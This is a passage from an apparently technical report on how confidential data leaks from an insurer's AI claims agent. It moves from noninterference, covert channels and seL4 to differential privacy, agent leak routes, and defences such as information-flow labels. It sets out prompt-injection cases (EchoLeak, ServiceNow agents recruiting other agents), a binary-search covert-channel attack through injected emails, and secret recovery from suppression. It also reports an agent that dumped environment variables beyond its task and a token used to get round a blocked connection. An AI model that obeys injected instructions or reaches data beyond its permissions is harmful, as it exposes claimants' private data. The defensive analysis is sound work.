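The definition of zero leakage also depends on what the observer can see. The usual guarantee covers the program's output but ignores whether and when the program stops. This makes proofs much easier, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish, and exact running times depend on the hardware.

A program could read one secret bit, run forever if the bit is 1, and print "done" if it is 0. Every run that finishes produces the same output, so the program meets the usual guarantee. But an observer who knows roughly how long a run should take can still work out the bit.

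An attacker who can repeat the run can turn that one bit into many. Suppose the insurer's gateway lets through only one fixed acknowledgement, but the model follows instructions hidden in emails. An attacker who wants a nine-digit account number sends an email telling the agent that if the number is at least 500 million, it should keep rereading the file until it runs out of steps, and otherwise it should acknowledge the email as usual. If no acknowledgement arrives, the attacker knows the number is in the upper half of the range. The attacker then uses the next email to ask about half of what remains. Thirty emails are enough to find the number, because halving a billion possibilities thirty times leaves at most one.

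If the observer can watch a program's progress, a single run may be enough to reveal a secret. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, then gets stuck when it reaches the secret number, reveals that number completely.

The insurer could prevent the email attack by having separate software send the acknowledgement at a fixed time, whether or not the agent has finished. Every claimant would then wait equally long, and nothing the agent did could affect the message.

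### Measuring leakage in bits

Noninterference gives only a pass or a fail. To compare systems that fail, researchers measure how much the output reduces the observer's uncertainty about the secret. They write the uncertainty beforehand as H(S), where S is the secret. If its possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H(S) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

H(S|O) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the output O. The leakage is

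H(S) − H(S|O)

Leakage is zero exactly when the output and the secret are statistically independent. A system with noninterference therefore leaks zero bits, whatever the observer believed beforehand.

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If all of them are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 1,000,000,000, or about 29.9 bits. An agent that reveals the last four digits leaves 100,000 possibilities, or about 16.6 bits, so it has leaked about 13.3 bits.

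The measure is less helpful for a rare medical condition. Suppose 1 per cent of claimants have it and the agent truthfully answers whether a particular claimant does. The observer was already 99 per cent sure that the answer was no, so the uncertainty was only 0.08 bits. The answer removes all of it, so the average leakage is 0.08 bits, even though a "yes" reveals the condition entirely. If the agent answered this question about 100,000 claimants (an invented figure), it would leak about 8,000 bits, equivalent to about 270 account numbers, and expose all 1,000 people with the condition.

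Average leakage can also be low even if an agent occasionally causes a serious leak. An agent that reveals a whole account number once in 1,000 replies, and otherwise nothing, leaks an average of 0.03 bits per reply. An agent that always reveals whether the number is odd or even leaks one bit, more than thirty times as much, but probably harms nobody. A leakage target also needs a limit on what any single output may reveal. Such a limit would rule out the "yes" in the medical example, which makes the condition 100 times as probable as before.

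Any figure for leakage in bits also depends on an assumption about what the recipient already knows. An employer who knows that a claimant spent a month in hospital starts with different probabilities from a stranger, and the insurer rarely knows what information its correspondents have.

### How much covert leakage US military standards accepted

Bits are a more useful measure for covert channels, because an attacker who controls one can choose which secret to send. The US Department of Defense's computer security criteria, known as the Orange Book, set thresholds for these channels in the 1980s. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* covers storage channels, in which one process changes stored data that another can read, and timing channels, in which one process affects another's response times.

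The guideline treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, because some slow channels are deeply built into a system's design and would be expensive to restrict. It classes channels above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed inappropriate to call a system secure if secrets could leave as fast as a terminal produced its normal output. The system should let administrators audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, wherever possible.

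| Rate | Significance in the Orange Book | Time to send a nine-digit number | Time to send a 512-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | "High" above this rate | 0.3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 30 seconds | 8.5 minutes |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Auditing advised above this rate | 5 minutes | 85 minutes |

These thresholds reflect the cost of closing channels and the speed of old terminals, so they are a poor guide to whether a given secret is safe. A channel that would take months to send a large archive can send a cryptographic key in minutes, and that key may unlock the whole archive. The thresholds are especially unsuitable for the insurer's agent. If each of its one million replies a year carried one covert bit, the average rate would be about 0.03 bits per second. That is well below the auditing threshold, but the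 replies could leak about 33,000 account numbers in a year.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explained the analysis that the Orange Book required for its higher security classes. Developers had to look for covert channels, work out the maximum rate of each, handle them under a defined policy, and produce evidence that they had done so. A design change can remove some channels. For example, if programs share a pool of memory, one can signal to another by taking and releasing parts of it. Giving each program a fixed share prevents this. But Gligor warned that some covert channels will exist whatever access policy the system enforces.

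He also noted that the analysis is pointless if a system lets users decide who may receive their data, because a malicious program acting for a user can then send the data in an ordinary message rather than through a covert channel. Likewise, the insurer would gain little from measuring its agent's delays while the agent could still email any file to any address.

### The strongest proof so far

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues published what they believed was the first complete, machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the code of a general-purpose microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. The microkernel, also called seL4, can divide a computer into partitions, and the proof shows that information moves between them only as the configured policy allows. This property is a version of noninterference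 that permits flows along specified paths.

The proof covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. It assumes an attacker who controls every program running on the kernel after start-up and knows the code and configuration of the whole system. The attacker lacks only the contents of the partitions that the policy keeps secret.

The researchers did most of their reasoning about a simpler specification of the kernel, then relied on an earlier proof that the C code behaves only as the specification permits. Noninterference complicated this approach because a specification often leaves choices open, and an implementation could make those choices depend on a secret. The team therefore had to remove every open choice whose result a program could detect. That took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The earlier proof of the C code had taken about 25 person-years.

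The work also exposed channels that surprised people who had used seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability, or access token, for it disappears, so the effect of one partition deleting its capability can depend on whether another partition still has one. The team closed this channel by requiring a spare copy that no partition can reach, so that the last capability never disappears.

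Murray and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. They also required a configuration in which devices cannot access memory directly and only the timer can interrupt the processor. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the remaining assumptions include the correctness of about 1,200 lines of start-up code. It also says that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute", because they cover only the channels in the model.

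Experience supports both the proof and the warning. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. seL4 release 17.0.0 then fixed faults in code that the proofs do not cover, some of which Anthropic had reported.

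The most important exclusion is timing. Programs in different partitions share the processor's caches, which hold recently used data for quick access. One program can fill a cache, which slows another down, and the second can read the delay as a signal. Murray and colleagues thought that nobody could fully prevent these timing channels on commodity hardware, and that an operator could at best reduce their capacity.

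*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, July 2026) reports on efforts to extend the proof to timing. The operating system has to give each partition its own share of a cache, or clear the cache and wait for a fixed time before switching partitions. Sison's research group had earlier found that the Intel-type and Arm processors it tested could not clear some components of this kind, so some channels could not be closed. A newer research platform has the missing features, but the proof that seL4 uses them correctly is unfinished.

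For the insurer, seL4 could keep the agent's work for one claimant separate from its work for another. But if the security policy lets the partition with the claim file send messages to the mail server, the proof doesn't limit what those messages contain, so the agent could email the wrong diagnosis and the theorem would still hold.

### Why useful answers leak

The insurer cannot close that gap by forbidding all information flow from claim files to outgoing mail. If no reply could depend on a claim file, two claimants who asked the same question would have to get the same answer, and no claimant could find out when the insurer would pay for their operation.

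Telling a claimant her own payment date is not a leak, because she is entitled to know it, but the date may depend on facts she is not entitled to know. Suppose an insurer investigates 20 of every 1,000 claims for fraud and holds back payment on them (all figures invented). If it pays every other claim promptly, a delay reveals an investigation. The insurer could hide this by delaying some of the other claims at random. With 20 such delays, half of the claimants who wait are under investigation, and with 180, a tenth are. A delay would reveal nothing only if all 980 other claimants had to wait too.

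Engineers use "declassification" to mean the deliberate, authorised release of information derived from confidential data. The insurer might authorise its agent to tell each claimant her payment date, and aim for no leakage beyond that. This is achievable in principle, but whoever authorises the release also accepts whatever a recipient can infer from it.

The format of a reply also limits how much it can leak. A reply that must be one of 365 dates carries at most 8.5 bits of information, even if an attacker controls the model completely. A freely worded letter of 1,000 characters has room for about a hundred account numbers written out in full.

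### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes the trade between usefulness and leakage precise for questions about groups, such as how many claimants have a certain condition. The program adds randomness to its answer so that no single person's record affects it much. Formally, let M be the program, and let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set E of possible answers,

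Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E]

Here e is about 2.718, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0, the two probabilities must be equal. Changing one record at a time can turn any database into any other of the same size, so the answer then cannot depend on the data at all. Perfect privacy in this sense is noninterference, and it makes the answer useless.

When ε is above zero, allowing more leakage makes the insurer's answer more accurate. A standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε to the true count. If 1,000 claimants have the condition, ε = 0.1 gives an answer that is typically wrong by about 10, which is good enough for most planning. At ε = 0.01, the typical error is about 100.

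The guarantee limits what any single answer can reveal, which the average in bits does not. An observer might know everyone else's records and think there is a 1 per cent chance that the remaining claimant has the condition. From an exact count, the observer could work out whether the claimant has it. With ε = 0.1, no answer can raise the observer's estimate above about 1.1 per cent, and with ε = 1 the limit is about 2.7 per cent.

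Repeated questions weaken the protection, because an observer can average the answers and cancel out most of the noise. The values of ε add up, so 100 answers at 0.1 give a total of 10. At that total, the odds can shift by a factor of up to about 22,000, so the limit offers almost no protection. The insurer would have to set a total in advance and refuse further questions once the agent had used it up.

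Differential privacy doesn't help with most of the agent's work. A payment date is useful only if it depends heavily on one person's record, and differential privacy prevents that dependence. The method suits an agent that produces statistics for managers, but not one that answers claimants' letters.

### Systems that reach zero

An agent cannot leak anything from the claim files if it never has access to them and their contents are also absent from its memory, its instructions and its model's training data. It could still explain how to make a claim or which documents to send, but not what had happened to a particular person's claim. Staff would have to answer letters asking about that.

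Alternatively, the agent could read every file but have no outward channel. The insurer would run the model on its own isolated computers, since sending a file to a supplier's model is itself an outward flow. Only authorised staff would see the results. The agent could summarise medical reports or look for signs of fraud across thousands of claims. Even then, zero leakage lasts only until somebody acts on the results. If a clerk rejects a claim after reading the agent's summary, the claimant can infer something about the summary.

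The insurer might then let the agent draft replies for clerks to check and send. If each check took two minutes (an invented figure), a million replies a year would take about 33,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 20 clerks. The clerks could catch a diagnosis in a letter to the wrong person, but would probably miss information that a compromised model had encoded in its choice of words.

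## How confidential data leaves an agent system

The insurer's agent has to open claim files and write to strangers, so it can't eliminate leaks by giving up either ability. Confidential data can leave it by at least five routes, three of which need no attacker. The table shows how each route works in the insurer's agent and whether an ordinary content filter, which searches outgoing letters for things like account numbers and medical terms, would detect the leak.

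| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it | Would a content filter notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged sharing | A claimant's question and her whole file | A letter that mentions the fraud investigation | The claimant | Sometimes, if the wording is on its list |
| Injected instructions | An email with hidden text | Another claimant's bank details | The attacker | Only if the details leave in a letter and in plain form |
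| Reading too much | A question about a payment date | The complete file, sent to the model for processing | The model's supplier | No, because the file doesn't leave in a letter |
| Handoffs, memory and logs | A diagnosis needed for one task | Copies in messages between agents, stored notes and logs | Other suppliers, engineers, later claimants | No, unless a copy reaches a letter |
| Traces in harmless answers | An account number the agent must keep secret | An answer that omits the number but depends on it | A correspondent who has studied the model | No |

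### Misjudging what to share

An agent can leak data by misjudging what a recipient should know. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, measured how often this happens when nobody is attacking the agent. They ran real software for six services, including email, team chat and a calendar, and filled it with invented records. Agents worked through 389 tasks, finding the records for themselves and finishing with an action such as sending a message. Each task had a list of sensitive facts that the action should not reveal. Three language models from different companies checked each final action, and the task counted as a leak if at least two found a listed fact in it.

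Agents built on five models leaked in 46.8 per cent of tasks on average. The rate ranged from 33.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 58.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Adding a general instruction to respect privacy reduced the average only to 43.0 per cent.

These rates do not predict how often the insurer's agent would leak. Every scenario contained sensitive facts that an agent could wrongly disclose, whereas many claims letters offer no such opportunity. But Wang and Zhang think their rates are too low, because they had to leave out scenarios involving group conversations. Nobody has yet checked the three judges' verdicts against human ones. The small effect of the privacy instruction is more useful to the insurer, because it suggests that a sentence in the agent's standing instructions is a weak control.

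Without any safeguard, 79.2 per cent of the sensitive facts entered the agent's context window before it wrote anything, often because one record contained both what the task needed and what the agent should not disclose. The insurer's claim files also mix the two. An agent that opens a file to find a payment date also receives the investigators' notes, and then has to leave them out of its letter.

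Wang and Zhang also tested a safeguard in which a second model lists the information the agent has read and checks each outgoing message against the list. It can let an item through, replace it with something vaguer or block it. They tried three rules for making that decision:

- Does the item identify someone other than the user? This rule cut the average leak rate to 26.5 per cent.
- Does the task need the item? The rate fell to 19.7 per cent.
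- Is it appropriate to tell this recipient this fact about this person, for this purpose? The rate fell to 17.8 per cent.

The rule about identity is the closest to an ordinary content filter, and it worked least well. Telling a claimant that their claim is "with the investigations team" identifies nobody new, but it reveals the investigation. The same words are harmless in a note to the investigators, so a filter that checks only the wording cannot tell the two cases apart.

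Even with the best rule, the agent leaked data in more than one task in six. The second model failed to list 29.5 per cent of the sensitive facts the agent read, so it could not check for them. The safeguard also lets messages through if it fails, and Wang and Zhang warn against relying on it to stop an attacker.

### Instructions hidden in emails and tickets

Prompt injection lets an outsider choose what the agent discloses. The best-known case in an office product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and published the details that June, after Microsoft had dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

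The attacker sent an employee one email with instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material. The instructions were to put some of this material into a web address in the answer. The software displaying the answer then contacted the address automatically to load an image, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

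Microsoft had defences against this. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the email evaded a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions and got around the software that removed suspicious links. A filter on outgoing email would not have helped, because the data left the system in a request for an image.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw as critical but said nobody had exploited it outside research, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The flaw is therefore evidence that such an attack can work against a widely used product, but not of how often attackers succeed. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Willison (2025) counts it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He says these attacks share a "lethal trifecta" of access to private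 data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out.

The insurer's agent needs all three to do its job. The gateway would not stop bank details that the agent copied into the text of a reply to the attacker's own claim, and it covers only the mail server. If clerks review the agent's drafts in a browser that loads images automatically, an attacker could get data out through the browser before anyone sends the letter.

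Injected instructions can also spread from one agent to another. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can call on each other for help. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, created a user who could file tickets but could not read other people's. He filed a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into his ticket, and to find another agent if it could not do so itself.

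An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent was only meant to read and summarise tickets, so it recruited another that could change records. The confidential text ended up in Costello's ticket, where his low-privileged account could read it. In other tests, he got agents to send data out by email and to give a user administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

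Every access check could pass because, by default, the agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task. This is the confused deputy problem again, this time involving two agents. Copying the text required no outgoing message, so an email filter would have had nothing to inspect.

ServiceNow told Costello the system was operating "as designed", according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The company revised its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello argued that customers should have to switch it on themselves.

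ServiceNow's answer accurately describes the software. Customers can require a person's approval before powerful agents act, or put those agents in separate teams so that harmless agents cannot recruit them. But confidential text still reached a user who had no right to read it, which is a leak whether or not the designers intended the behaviour that caused it. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour in this case. An insurer that buys an agent from a supplier could get the same answer after a leak, so it needs to check the default settings before the agent handles any claims.

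### Reading more than the task needs

Data can also leave without the agent writing to anyone. Unless the insurer runs the model on its own computers, each file the agent opens goes to the company that hosts the model.

According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (November 2026), an engineer asked a coding agent to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the agent to an access token stored in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords and credentials for the company's personnel and business intelligence systems. The agent read the whole file in each of ten sessions over three weeks, and each time sent its contents to an outside AI service.

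When the agent later worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and that often include passwords. This exposed more credentials. The agent then wrote that the credentials had been exposed and recommended replacing them.

This account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose monitoring product observed the sessions. TechRadar does not name the company involved or cite independent confirmation, and it reports no misuse of the passwords. The mechanism is still plausible, because agents commonly read whole files and must send what they read to the model.

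Sending data to a model supplier is a leak if the company has not permitted it. An insurer's contract may allow its supplier to process claim files, but it would probably not cover passwords for the payroll system. Even authorised transfers increase the harm if the supplier later suffers a breach. If an agent needs one payment date but sends a forty-page claim file, the supplier also holds diagnoses and fraud notes that were not needed for the task.

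A content filter on the insurer's letters would miss this route. The insurer could add a filter on the connection to the supplier to look for passwords. But that filter would have to let confidential medical text through, since some tasks depend on it, and it could not identify the unnecessary parts without information about what each task required.

NordLayer also described an employee whose agent could not reach some internal documents through the company's approved connection. The employee asked whether a new access token would let the agent reach them another way, and it did. The insurer could make the same mistake by blocking access to fraud notes in its claims database tool but leaving them available through a general document search.

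### Handoffs, memory and logs

Companies often divide work among several agents, and each handoff creates another copy of the data. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) studied this in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, using 485 scenarios from corporate, financial, medical and legal work. They ran each scenario with groups of two to ten agents, connected in different ways, and monitored seven places where data could appear: the final answer, messages between agents, requests to tools, the tools' results, shared memory, logs, and files the agents produced.

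Adding agents changed who received protected data, but the share of scenarios in which it leaked somewhere stayed between about 61 and 63 per cent. With no attacker, protected data reached at least one of the added agents in 35.3 per cent of scenarios when one coordinator directed six workers, and in 49.9 per cent when seven agents worked in a hierarchy with two levels of managers. The rate was about 45 per cent for groups of both four and ten agents that could all talk to each other, so the number of agents mattered less than how they were connected.

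These figures depend partly on the study's design. Ogundoyin and Ikram added agents without extending anyone's permissions, so any protected data that reached a new agent counted as a violation. A real company would authorise some of its added agents to see some of the data. Leakage also varied about 150-fold between the software frameworks used to coordinate the agents. The insurer can learn from the study that handoffs leak data, but would have to measure its own system to find out how much.

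Agents disclosed the protected value 25.9 per cent of the time when a message asked them to confirm something, and less than 3 per cent of the time for every other kind of message. Suppose the insurer's agent passes an approved claim to a sub-agent that makes payments. The sub-agent needs only an amount and an account number, but if it asks the first agent to confirm what the claim is for, it may also receive the diagnosis. If a different supplier runs the sub-agent, the diagnosis has then left the insurer without appearing in any letter.

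Checking only final answers would miss many of these disclosures. Such checks missed 41.7 per cent of violations in the earlier AgentLeak study, which Ogundoyin and Ikram cite and from which they took their scenarios. Filtering every internal message can also block disclosures that the agents are supposed to make. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's own tests, removing every sensitive value that a detector found reduced the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 96.7 to 28.3 per cent, but kept only 20.5 per cent of the permitted disclosures. A filter that also took the recipient into account kept 94.1 per cent of them, with a similar rate of unauthorised disclosure, 29.25 per cent. Almost all the remaining leaks were values the detector had missed.

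Data also spreads over time through the agent's memory and through logs. A log of everything the agent read contains the claim files, so the engineers who maintain the log can read them even without permission to open the claims database.

Files that agents write for their own use have already exposed passwords. Claude Code asks developers for permission before it runs a command. If they choose not to be asked again, it saves the approved command in a settings file, including any password the command contains. Some developers published their project folders with that file included. Apiiro, a security vendor, found 2,539 exposed credentials across 1,994 public projects, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. The credentials included one project owner's password for a database of medical records.

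Scanners that search code for secrets often missed these passwords. They look for recognisable formats, such as a long random string with a supplier's prefix, but a password inside a saved command can look like an ordinary word. Anthropic said it was looking into ways to prevent the problem.

### Traces of a secret in harmless answers

An answer can reveal a secret without containing it, whereas in the routes described so far, the confidential data itself ends up somewhere it should not be. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested this on eight commercial models. They gave each model a random number, told it to keep the number secret, and then asked for something unrelated, such as a list of twenty other random numbers.

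The eight models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. The requests ranged from polite questions to demands that the model ignore its instructions.

The researchers then trained a smaller language model to guess the secret from the harmless answers. They gave the same commercial model many secrets of their own choosing and trained the smaller model on its answers, so that it could learn how each secret affected them. An outsider could do the same through the public version of a model without touching the insurer's system, so only the model's supplier would see the requests. Collecting the full set of answers for two-digit secrets cost about $134 for Claude Opus 4.6.

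With the most revealing prompts, this method recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82 per cent of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44 per cent from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A random guess at a four-digit secret would be right once in 10,000 attempts. To reach 82 per cent, the observer had to choose each new request based on the digits already recovered. With fixed requests, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 44 per cent. For eight-digit secrets, the method recovered at most 41 per cent of individual digits, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

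#### Why avoiding a number reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues think the main cause is what they call suppression. A model that must protect a number avoids writing it, even when the number would be a harmless part of the answer. Suppose a model must protect 42 and somebody asks it for 1,000 random two-digit numbers. If the list were random, the chance of 42 being missing would be about 1 in 23,000, so its absence reveals that 42 is the protected number. Real models do not choose numbers evenly, so the observer first has to learn which numbers each model tends to produce.

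Several results support this explanation. Models that avoided the secret more strongly tended to leak more. When the context also contained other numbers of the same length, the method recovered the protected number far more often than chance in most of the models that leaked, but recovered the others only about as often as chance. A stricter instruction can also make a secret easier to recover. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a long and emphatic confidentiality policy, the method identified 64 per cent of the digits in two-digit secrets, compared with 5 per cent, which is below chance, when the instruction was "Keep it private".

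The explanation is incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily regardless of the wording, and Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more than GPT-5.4 even though it avoided the secret slightly less. The link between avoidance and leakage comes mainly from the difference between models that leak and models that do not, so it does not explain why some of the leaky models leak more than others.

The method never did better than chance at four digits or more with GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, which also showed little tendency to avoid the secret. This kind of leakage is therefore not inevitable in current models, although GPT-5.4 nano is small and may be less suitable for complex claims work.

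#### What the method needs

To infer the secret, an observer has to know its length. The instructions also have to identify a particular value as protected, since a general request for discretion gives the model nothing specific to avoid. Requests for lists of numbers revealed the most, while recipes, stories and ordinary conversation revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets.

Ordinary text can still carry a weaker trace of a secret. In a separate test with 178 real users' requests, the researchers removed every digit from the answers of six models. From the remaining text, they could still identify a one-digit secret more often than chance for all six, and 61 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6.

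In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages while it held a random selection of facts about one fictional person. A trained classifier then predicted which facts the model had been given. It correctly flagged 64 per cent of the facts that were present, but also flagged 32 per cent of those that were absent. In one case it correctly flagged that the model had been given the fact that the person had read two books on adoption, although the email was about productivity at work. A model that only read the messages for disclosed facts found 8 per cent of the facts that were present, with far fewer false alarms. One such message is weak evidence about a person, but even weak evidence of the confidential facts violates noninterference.

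Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for a similar effect and found no convincing sign of it. They compared pairs of runs that differed only in a secret, using 33 features of the agents' behaviour. The one clear difference seemed to come from how they had constructed the runs. This does not contradict the other result, because they did not train a decoder on the wording of the answers. But their finding suggests that the trace is hard to find without studying the particular model.

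Fairoze and colleagues also tested an active attack, in which injected instructions directed the model to leak the secret. The attack recovered a complete nine-digit US Social Security number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had revealed the number when asked for it directly.

For the insurer, a bank account number meets two of the conditions for the passive method. Its length is often public knowledge, and a cautious engineer might name it in the agent's instructions as something never to reveal. The remaining obstacle is that a claims agent has little reason to write lists of random numbers for a stranger. If it agrees to do so, neither the gateway nor a content filter will detect a problem in the reply. A test that only asks the agent for the account number would not reveal the problem either, since all eight models passed that test.

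## Limiting what the agent reads and where data may go

Before considering any defence against attackers, the insurer can close some leak routes by keeping data away from the agent. The agent will still need access to some confidential data, and software around the model can control where anything derived from that data goes.

### Removing data the task does not need

Language models are poor at deciding what to leave out. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models released in 2024 twenty everyday requests, such as emailing a manager to ask for a day off. Between 81 and 88 per cent of the tool calls contained sensitive details that the tool did not need. All three models told the manager about the user's panic attacks. When the instructions asked for discretion and gave examples, the share was still between 36 and 76 per cent. These models are old, but the newer ones that Wang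 and Zhang tested barely responded to a privacy instruction.

Li and Xu's remedy is software that intercepts and rewrites each tool call. For instance, it changes a weather request that names a cancer hospital so that it names only the city. On 307 calls, the software cut their own "privacy cost" score by 81 to 92 per cent while keeping the information each tool required. The score weights each unneeded detail by its sensitivity and by how far the user can trust the recipient. The software relies heavily on pattern matching, and on their benchmark it recognised only about 43 per cent of direct identifiers such as phone numbers. It also does not defend against prompt injection.

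The insurer could use such a filter to stop its agent telling a garage's booking system about a driver's injuries. But the filter acts after the model has read the file, when the model's supplier already has a copy. *Minim* (2026) describes an earlier filter for agents that operate a computer screen. A program on the user's device removes or generalises whatever the task doesn't need before sending anything to a remote model. The insurer's database tool could do the same by returning a payment date instead of the whole claim file.

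Something then has to decide which fields each task needs. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that more capable models can work with less private detail, but that current models are poor at predicting how little they need. The insurer would do better to list the fields itself for each common type of request, and to send unusual emails to a clerk.

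The agent can also use some secrets without reading them. To pay a claim, it needs to refer to the claimant's bank account but doesn't need to see the account number. The database can give it a reference to the account, and the payment software can fill in the number. The number should not appear in the agent's instructions either, because a model can reveal a number by avoiding it.

### Splitting the agent in two

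The combination of reading strangers' emails, opening confidential files and writing to outsiders made EchoLeak possible, but the insurer does not have to give one model all three abilities.

It could have one model read the email, with no access to claims or outgoing mail, and let it output only one of twelve request types (an invented figure). Ordinary software would then find the claim registered to the sender and fetch the fields for that request type. Another model, which never sees the email, would write the reply, and the gateway would send it to the address on record. An attacker who fully controlled the model that reads the email could only choose among the twelve types, which is at most 3.6 bits of influence, and every choice would lead to a reply about the sender's own claim.

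This works for routine questions. It fails when a claimant writes that her surgeon has postponed the operation and asks whether she will still be paid in May, because the model writing the reply needs that information. If the insurer passes her sentence along, untrusted text and confidential data are back in the same context. Dividing the work among agents also protects little when one agent can freely recruit another, as ServiceNow's agents showed.

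Willison proposed a more flexible split, the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes it, a privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data and has no tools. This keeps an attacker from choosing the agent's actions, but the agent can still carry out a legitimate action on the wrong data, such as sending a letter that contains another claimant's diagnosis.

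### Labels and the two rules

Ordinary access control cannot prevent that either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes access control as a gate that only grants or denies requests for a resource, and recommends adding information-flow control. Information-flow control labels each piece of data, carries the labels through every step, and blocks flows that break the policy.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out a version for AI agents. A label can have two parts, whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter value of each part. It is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. If the sources have sets of readers R₁ and R₂, then

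readers of the result = R₁ ∩ R₂

The software does not try to work out which source influenced the model's output. It assumes that everything in the context did.

Two rules then apply when the model requests a tool call:

- **The trust rule:** the agent may take a consequential action only if it made the decision in a trusted context.
- **The reader rule:** the agent may send data only to recipients who are all allowed to read it.

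Suppose a claimant emails about repairs to her car and copies in the garage. The label on her claim file allows the claimant, the adjuster and the auditor to read it. The label on the email allows the claimant, the adjuster and the garage. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes carries the label

{claimant, adjuster, auditor} ∩ {claimant, adjuster, garage} = {claimant, adjuster}

The agent is allowed to reply to the claimant or write to the adjuster. If it tries to reply to everyone on the email, including the garage, the software blocks the message because the garage isn't allowed to read the claim file. It would block even a message that only thanked the garage for its quote, since the label depends on what the model has read, not on what it wrote.

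Now suppose the email hides an instruction to open a second claimant's file, and the model follows it. The second file's readers are that claimant, the adjuster and the auditor. The adjuster is now the only person allowed to read everything the agent has read, so the agent can no longer write to the person who sent the email. The reader rule therefore stops a letter quoting the wrong medical report, which the insurer's gateway would have let through, and nobody has to recognise the quotation or detect the attack. The drawback is that a clerk has to finish the task.

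The trust rule covers harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as changing the bank account on a claim. The email is untrusted, so once the agent has read it, the agent is not allowed to change the account.

Costa and colleagues point out that neither rule is enough alone. The reader rule still lets an attacker influence what the agent writes to permitted readers. The trust rule may let the agent send a file to someone with no right to it, on the assumption that a trusted user wanted this. That assumption is risky for medical files, because models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. The insurer can't apply the trust rule to its replies, because every reply follows an untrusted email. It should apply the reader rule to every outgoing message and keep the trust rule for payments and changes to records.

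The same labels have to follow data into the agent's memory. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to compile a list of valuable customers. The list contains no incomes, so a memory system that checks only content will release it to a marketing agent that isn't allowed to see incomes. Sangaraju and Vissa's system records every database column behind a stored result and releases the result only to agents with permission to see all the sensitive columns. In their experiments, content checks alone let 19 to 26 per cent of results leak between departments. Tracking the columns removed these leaks, but only once the records of where results came from were 75 to 90 per cent complete.

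### CaMeL: planning before reading

If the model reads an untrusted email directly, the trust rule blocks most of the actions it might take next. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with optional prompt injection attacks. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed 98.8 per cent of the banking tasks without the rules and 37.5 per cent with them. On the chat tasks, completion fell from 93.3 to 20 per cent.

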